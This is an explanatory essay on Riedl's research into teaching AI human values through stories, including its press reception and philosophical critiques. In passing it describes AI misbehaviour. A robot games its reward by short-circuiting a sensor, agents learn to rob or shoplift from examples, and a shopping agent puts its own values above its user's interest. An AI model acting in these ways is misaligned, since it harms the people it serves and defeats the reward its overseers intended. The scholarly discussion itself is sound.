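The literary scholar Angus Fletcher argued in Nautilus' *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels* (2021) that no progress of this kind was possible. He reasoned that a computer's processor can perform only the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. These yield equations, he said, which read the same in both directions, while causation runs only from cause to effect, as from a spark to a fire. Since stories consist of causes and effects, he concluded that a computer can neither write nor understand them. He thought human brains can because neurons pass signals in a single direction.

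The step from logic to equations is mistaken. AND, OR and NOT can express one-way relations, since "if it rains, the street is wet" means "it is not raining, or the street is wet". When someone hoses down a dry street without rain, that statement is still true, but its reverse, "if the street is wet, it is raining", is false. Fletcher is right that an if-then statement is not yet a cause. In his example, Bob buys toothpaste and a toothbrush because he wants clean teeth, and neither purchase causes the other. But an ordinary program can store a causal link from the wish to each purchase, then calculate that free toothpaste would not affect toothbrush sales, while a loss of interest in clean teeth would lower sales of both. Finding the right links is difficult, and people often supply them, but a standard processor can do the calculation.

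Fletcher's contrast between computers and the brain has a similar problem. Logic gates, like neurons, pass signals one way, from input to output. Fletcher concedes that a computer's parts work by cause and effect, but maintains that the logic they carry out is timeless. If the direction of the signals doesn't count for computers, it is hard to see why it should count for neurons.

Fletcher also wrote that computers cannot "pen the clumsiest fairytale", but Riedl's story planner had written one by 2010. In a tale reproduced in Riedl's slides, the vizier Jafar falls in love with Jasmine and sends the knight Aladdin to take a magic lamp from a dragon. Jafar uses the lamp to have a genie enchant Jasmine, Aladdin kills the genie, and Jafar and Jasmine marry. The prose is clumsy, but each important event makes a later one possible. Fletcher could reply that people had written the planner's rules,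 and Riedl himself asked whether the creativity belonged to the system or to the engineer. That reply would not apply to language models, which learn from text without anyone writing such rules.

Fletcher's phrase for computer fiction, "word soups", fits the tobacco beetles quite well, but he mistook a weakness of the programs for a permanent limit of the machines. His argument about processors doesn't settle the separate question of whether a computer can write a *good* novel. People in the film business are taking the competition seriously. Georgia Tech reports that a panel of *Star Trek* actors and AI experts in November 2026 discussed whether resisting AI in Hollywood is futile.

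### What reading did not teach

Large language models also offer a rough test of Riedl's hope that machines could learn values by reading, because their training text includes books and much of the internet. Riedl and Desai recall that GPT-2 and early versions of GPT-3 frequently produced harmful output. They say this happened because a model trained only to predict text produces whatever is likely to appear in its source text, which is "not held to any set of human values".

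That is compatible with the 2016 claim that stories encode their writers' values, though it sounds like the opposite. Writers have many different values, and they write convincing villains. A model that predicts text well also has to predict what villains say and do, much as Quixote learned to rob a bank from stories about robbers.

Developers therefore add what Riedl and Desai call alignment training. They first train the model on examples of preferred responses, which override some of the patterns it learned from its source text. A classifier then scores the model's answers, and further training makes low-scoring answers less likely. The classifier may have learned from human judgments or may be a weaker language model. This setup resembles the normative prior trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, except that judgments collected for the purpose replace the comic strip. According to Riedl and Desai,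 developers have largely settled on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the criteria.

This counts against the strong version of machine enculturation, in which reading alone would make a machine behave well. A weaker version is still possible, in which alignment training works as well as it does because the model has already learned from its reading what polite and honest behavior looks like. The history of GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't settle this, because nobody removed the stories from their training data to see what would change. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with stories about good conduct and one without, and compare how they behave before and after alignment training.

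Riedl had also expected skill with stories to help assistants work out what users want. Riedl and Desai credit alignment training with making models better at filling in the unstated parts of a request.

The 2025 paper by Riedl and Desai treats the pharmacy problem as a question of "implied authority." Under the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, an agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl had once regretted that humanity has no user manual. For buying and selling, he and Desai found a partial one in rules that courts have developed over centuries. It is partial because judging what is reasonable still depends on the common sense that Riedl wanted machines to get from stories.

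The law also led Riedl and Desai to a problem that the 2016 argument did not cover. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a record player for under $500, and it buys from a seller committed to ending animal cruelty instead of the cheapest one. The agent has acted on a value that many people would admire, but its user has paid more than necessary. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. They conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to their users except where that would break the law, and to disclose whom they represent.

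*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a protection outside the machine. An absent-minded historian asks an agent for a rare book without setting a maximum price. The cheapest copy costs $24 million, and the agent tries to buy it, but her credit card company declines the payment.

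## How the argument was received

Georgia Tech announced Quixote on 12 February 2016, the day the Phoenix workshop opened. The announcement, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, began with fears that robots might harm people and calls to ban robotics research, then presented Quixote as an answer. The Guardian covered the work on 18 February, according to Georgia Tech's *Robots could learn human values by reading stories, research suggests* (2016), and coverage elsewhere was mostly favorable.

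Some reporters described the long-term hope as if it had already been achieved. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* credited the team with giving robots a broad sense of what human cultures allow and forbid, but Quixote had learned only to follow scripts for particular tasks. The article did mention that Quixote works best on jobs very similar to its stories, and that heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking the rules. The World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016) added that a robot that can learn good behavior can presumably learn bad behavior too.

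The US Office of Naval Research, which helped fund the work, went further in its press release *Story Time* (2016), announcing that researchers had created a "human user manual" for robots. Riedl's argument had started from the absence of such a manual. The release gives the same success rate as the Discover article, based on 500,000 simulations, but doesn't define success either. Marc Steinberg, the program manager, suggested that telling stories could one day be an effective way to interact with robots. He expected robots to become a larger part of military life, in jobs such as clearing mines and moving equipment.

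Ethicists were interested but more cautious. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the Center for American Progress, told Vice that the idea seemed "very sensible", because fiction gives access to other people's inner lives and writers use it to experiment with social values. He also called the choice of stories "a political question". Keats reported in Discover that Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, thought it too soon to settle on one technique. The article's alternative was a system by the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, in which ethicists supply examples of good conduct and a program derives a general principle from them. Lin saw some value in all such projects, since people who want to teach a machine morality have to clarify their own.

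On LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* drew only a few comments. Academics paid more attention. The University of Kentucky's record of *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* lists 57 citations, which is respectable for an eight-page workshop paper, although some may be only passing mentions.

### Who picks the stories

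In *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Science Friday host Ira Flatow raised the worry that anyone who learned about life from television would think it was all shooting and cops and robbers. Riedl replied that machine learning picks out "the most prevalent signals", and that antiheroes are a small minority of what a society has produced. He told Keats that the sheer volume of literature should filter out individual biases, and told Vice that the machine should be given all of a culture's available stories so that it could find the "average behavior". He was uncomfortable with curation because a curator claims to know better than all of society what is right.

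Volume does remove some errors. Suppose that what a story conveys about a norm is v + b + e, where v is the norm as it should be, b is a slant that all the writers share, and e is one writer's quirk. The average over *n* stories is

v + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

If the quirks are independent, they tend to cancel as *n* grows, so the last term shrinks toward zero while the shared slant b stays the same. If nearly every writer in a society looks down on the same group, the machine will learn that prejudice more reliably from a million stories than from a hundred.

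A similar limit appears in the most technical response to the proposal, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true one. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so it gets no evidence that the reading is false. Stories can help because the robot can learn about showers from them without being in one.

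Everitt and colleagues proved that if at most *q* situations distort the reports an agent receives, the agent can learn the true value of any situation it receives reports about from more than 2*q* situations. With *q* = 2, five situations are enough, since at least three of the five reports must be correct and the agent can go with the majority. They concluded that learning values from stories was among the safest of the methods they compared, along with occasional careful evaluations by a human.

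This does support Riedl, but it covers only faults in how the stories reach the agent. The proof assumes that a story heard through a working channel is true. Everitt and colleagues warned that the selection of stories could introduce systematic bias. A robot that hears the same biased stories in five rooms will get the same wrong answer in all five.

A more basic problem with Riedl's reply to Flatow is that behavior can be common in stories without being approved of. Detective novels contain many murders but almost never present murder as acceptable. A program that counted how often each kind of behavior occurs in *Goofus & Gallant* would learn very little, because the comic pairs good behavior with bad, so the classifier needed labels to tell them apart.

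Riedl gave Flatow a better answer later in the interview. He said that villains tend to get their just deserts, so a machine should be able to learn that certain behaviors lead to bad outcomes. That would separate the behavior stories contain from the behavior they present as good. But the system would have to connect an act to its punishment many pages later. Quixote could not do this, and when it learned from stories about a bank robber, it rewarded the robbery.

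In practice, the group curated from the start instead of following the advice to put everything in. According to the Office of Naval Research, each story that people wrote for Quixote had to show socially appropriate behavior. For the 2019 classifier, Frazier and colleagues left out every *Goofus & Gallant* strip from before 1995 because social conventions had changed so much since the comic began in the 1940s. They also removed the racist and misogynistic entries from *Plotto*, 562 of its 1,462 plots, which would otherwise have been part of the average.

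In 2016 Riedl told Vice that it is always safer to give a machine more data than it needs. By 2025 he was explicitly emphasizing quality instead. In a paper he co-wrote that year, Al Nahian and colleagues argued that text scraped from the internet carries the biases of online communities, and that the solution is a "high-quality, well-curated dataset". They preferred their small comic-strip collection to much larger ones, such as one with 292,000 annotated everyday situations. They may well be right, but they didn't test this view in their experiments, because they trained no classifier on a larger collection for comparison.

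Riedl's worry about curators still applies. The comic's curators edit a children's magazine, and nobody elected them to speak for society. The researchers then made further choices, such as which years to include and which principles to use as labels. Moreno predicted this in 2016, saying there would be "judgments made at every point" in building such a system. So it seems better to select stories openly than to hope that a large enough collection will make selection unnecessary.

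One commenter on LessWrong suggested controlling the order of the stories instead of banning any. The machine would begin with simple tales of good and evil, as children do, and move on to morally complicated ones only after its basic morality had proved stable. It could still read Robin Hood eventually, but someone would have to decide which tales are simple and when the machine is ready for the others.

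### From "is" to "ought"

Even a perfect selection would leave a philosophical objection. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that much of the research on value alignment neglects what "value" means and risks the naturalistic fallacy, which is inferring what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. Their example is the argument that because few people tell the truth, not telling the truth is ethical. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise contains nothing about right and wrong.

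They called an approach "mimetic" if it aligns a machine by imitating what people do, prefer or say, and "anchored" if it ties the machine's behavior to values worth having for their own sake, such as honesty or health. An anchored machine might always be honest (with a few well-known exceptions), while a mimetic one would be about as honest as the average person.

The pharmacy errand can illustrate the objection. People in stories pay for their medicine, but it doesn't follow that a robot ought to pay. The argument needs another premise, most naturally that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accepted that this premise makes the argument valid, but gave two reasons to reject it. They argued that most people cheat a little, so machines that copied them would cause harm. They also argued that the premise is self-defeating, because people don't themselves want to have all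 the values they observe in others.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, added that whole societies have practiced and condoned slavery and racism. They called the idea of showing machines only good behavior reasonable, but pointed out that the machines' norms then come from the trainers' principles, which the trainers ought to state and defend. That is a fair description of what happened with the comic strip.

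Defenders of stories can reply that stories show idealized conduct as well as actual conduct. Riedl told Science Friday that writers give their protagonists the values "we wish to see in good upstanding citizens". This answers the point about cheating well, because a survey of shoppers would pick up petty dishonesty that a story about a decent person leaves out. It also weakens the charge of self-defeat, since people often do want to be more like the heroes they admire. The reply improves the data but leaves the logical gap open, because what a society admires is still a fact about that society. Slaveholding societies could write admiring stories about slaveholders, and a machine that learned its ideals from those stories would learn monstrous ones.

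It is also hard to reconcile with Riedl's other answer. He described average behavior to Vice and admirable behavior to Flatow. These are different targets, and the cheating objection applies fully to average behavior.

Another reply is that Riedl's group was only trying to match the norms of a given society. In 2016, Riedl said in Popular Science's *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?* that AI must "adopt the values of a particular society". The 2019 paper likewise used "normative" to mean whatever a society expects. Philosophers usually use the word for claims about what people ought to do, so it can hide the disagreement. If a classifier labels cutting in line non-normative in the group's sense, the label describes an American custom, and describing a custom accurately is not a fallacy.

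Kim and colleagues made the same allowance for research on public opinion about self-driving cars, provided nobody treats a summary of preferences as a moral guide. But Riedl's group wanted a guide, since it used the classifier to steer agents, so somebody has to judge that following these customs is good. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgment about paying at a pharmacy, but it would be false about a custom that excludes people from jobs because of their sex, and the stories might contain no sign of this.

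The alternative that Kim and colleagues proposed still uses observation. Under their generalization principle, people may act on their reasons only if they can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could do likewise while those reasons still held. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone did this, shops would install security and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails the test. The pharmacy robot's theft should fail for a similar reason, since a pharmacy that everyone robbed would lock up its medicine.

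The moral principle comes from reasoning, but the claim about what shopkeepers would do is factual, and Kim and colleagues suggested asking shop owners. Stories might supply some of the same information. On this view, stories would be useful in a more limited way than Riedl proposed. A machine would learn from them how people behave and what they expect, but it would not get the moral principle from them.

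### The comparison with learning from behavior

Kim and colleagues described Riedl and Harrison as using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behavior and infers the reward that person seems to be pursuing. This is inaccurate, because Quixote gets its reward from stories rather than from observing anyone. Harrison told WABE that most earlier systems had relied on human demonstrations, and that conveying values this way would take a great many of them, whereas stories are plentiful. *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022) draws the same distinction. The mistake barely affects Kim and colleagues' philosophical argument, though, because their definition of mimetic alignment includes imitating "linguistic expressions of value", which include stories.

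They put *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) in the same category, which is odder, because that paper criticizes inverse reinforcement learning. It mentions Riedl and Harrison only in passing, for training on "richer kinds of material". The Office of Naval Research also supported this work. Some of the paper's criticisms still apply to Quixote, though one largely doesn't.

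Arnold and colleagues imagined an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent. Buying it is worth 60 − 30 = 30 points. Stealing it is worth 60 points, minus a 100-point penalty if the agent is caught, or 60 − 100*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of getting caught. Ignoring a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing is worth more than buying whenever *p* is below 0.3. A second agent that learned by watching the first would learn to shoplift. Learning from stories has the same weakness when the characters are thieves, as Quixote's bank robbers showed.

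Arnold and colleagues also argued that inverse reinforcement learning cannot capture norms that depend on what happened earlier. For example, whether it is wrong to walk out of a pharmacy with medicine depends on whether the person has paid. If the agent's description of its situation doesn't record payment, any reward based on that description will be the same in both cases. Arnold and colleagues gave an abstract example in which an agent trained on such a reward breaks the rules half the time.

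Stories provide context fairly well because a plot records what came before, and Quixote rewards events only in their proper order. Frazier and colleagues acknowledged that the comic-strip classifier, by contrast, judges a single sentence without the events that led up to it.

Arnold and colleagues' broadest complaint was about accountability. People expect anyone who acts among them to be able to give reasons and to say what they would have done in other circumstances. An agent that has only learned from examples "might know what to do, but not why to do it". This applies to Quixote, which by Riedl's account had no rule against stealing. Arnold and colleagues preferred to write norms in logic and let the agent pursue its reward only within them, so that people could inspect and correct the norms. Kim and colleagues later replied that this approach still commits the naturalistic fallacy if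 the agent picks up moral norms from whatever it observes within those limits.

### Whose culture

When Flatow suggested that Riedl was putting his own moral values into the robot, Riedl answered that the values would belong to "whomever we choose to tell the stories". Frazier and colleagues described the comic-strip classifier's values as "Western (specifically American)". The people who labeled the *Plotto* test sentences were also based in the United States. For the 2025 release, Al Nahian and colleagues recruited workers only from English-speaking countries to choose principles for the comic.

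Even "American" may be too broad a description. The training sentences came from a single feature in a magazine for young children, and Americans disagree about many things that such a magazine would avoid.

Frazier and colleagues proposed retraining the classifier on labeled stories from other cultures, if researchers could find them. That is possible in principle, but other societies may have no comic that comes with its own labels, in which case researchers would have to pay local people to label stories.

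A machine sometimes needs to follow local norms. Kim and colleagues gave the example of a driver joining a busy road from a side street. In some parts of the world, drivers expect others to push in without waiting for a gap, and they make room. Elsewhere the same move is dangerous because nobody expects it. A self-driving car that followed the wrong country's custom could cause a crash, so the safe choice depends partly on the custom. It is harder to say what a home-care robot should do when a patient and the patient's children grew up with different ideas about privacy or obedience. Retraining could produce a classifier for each culture, but someone would still have to decide which one the robot should use.
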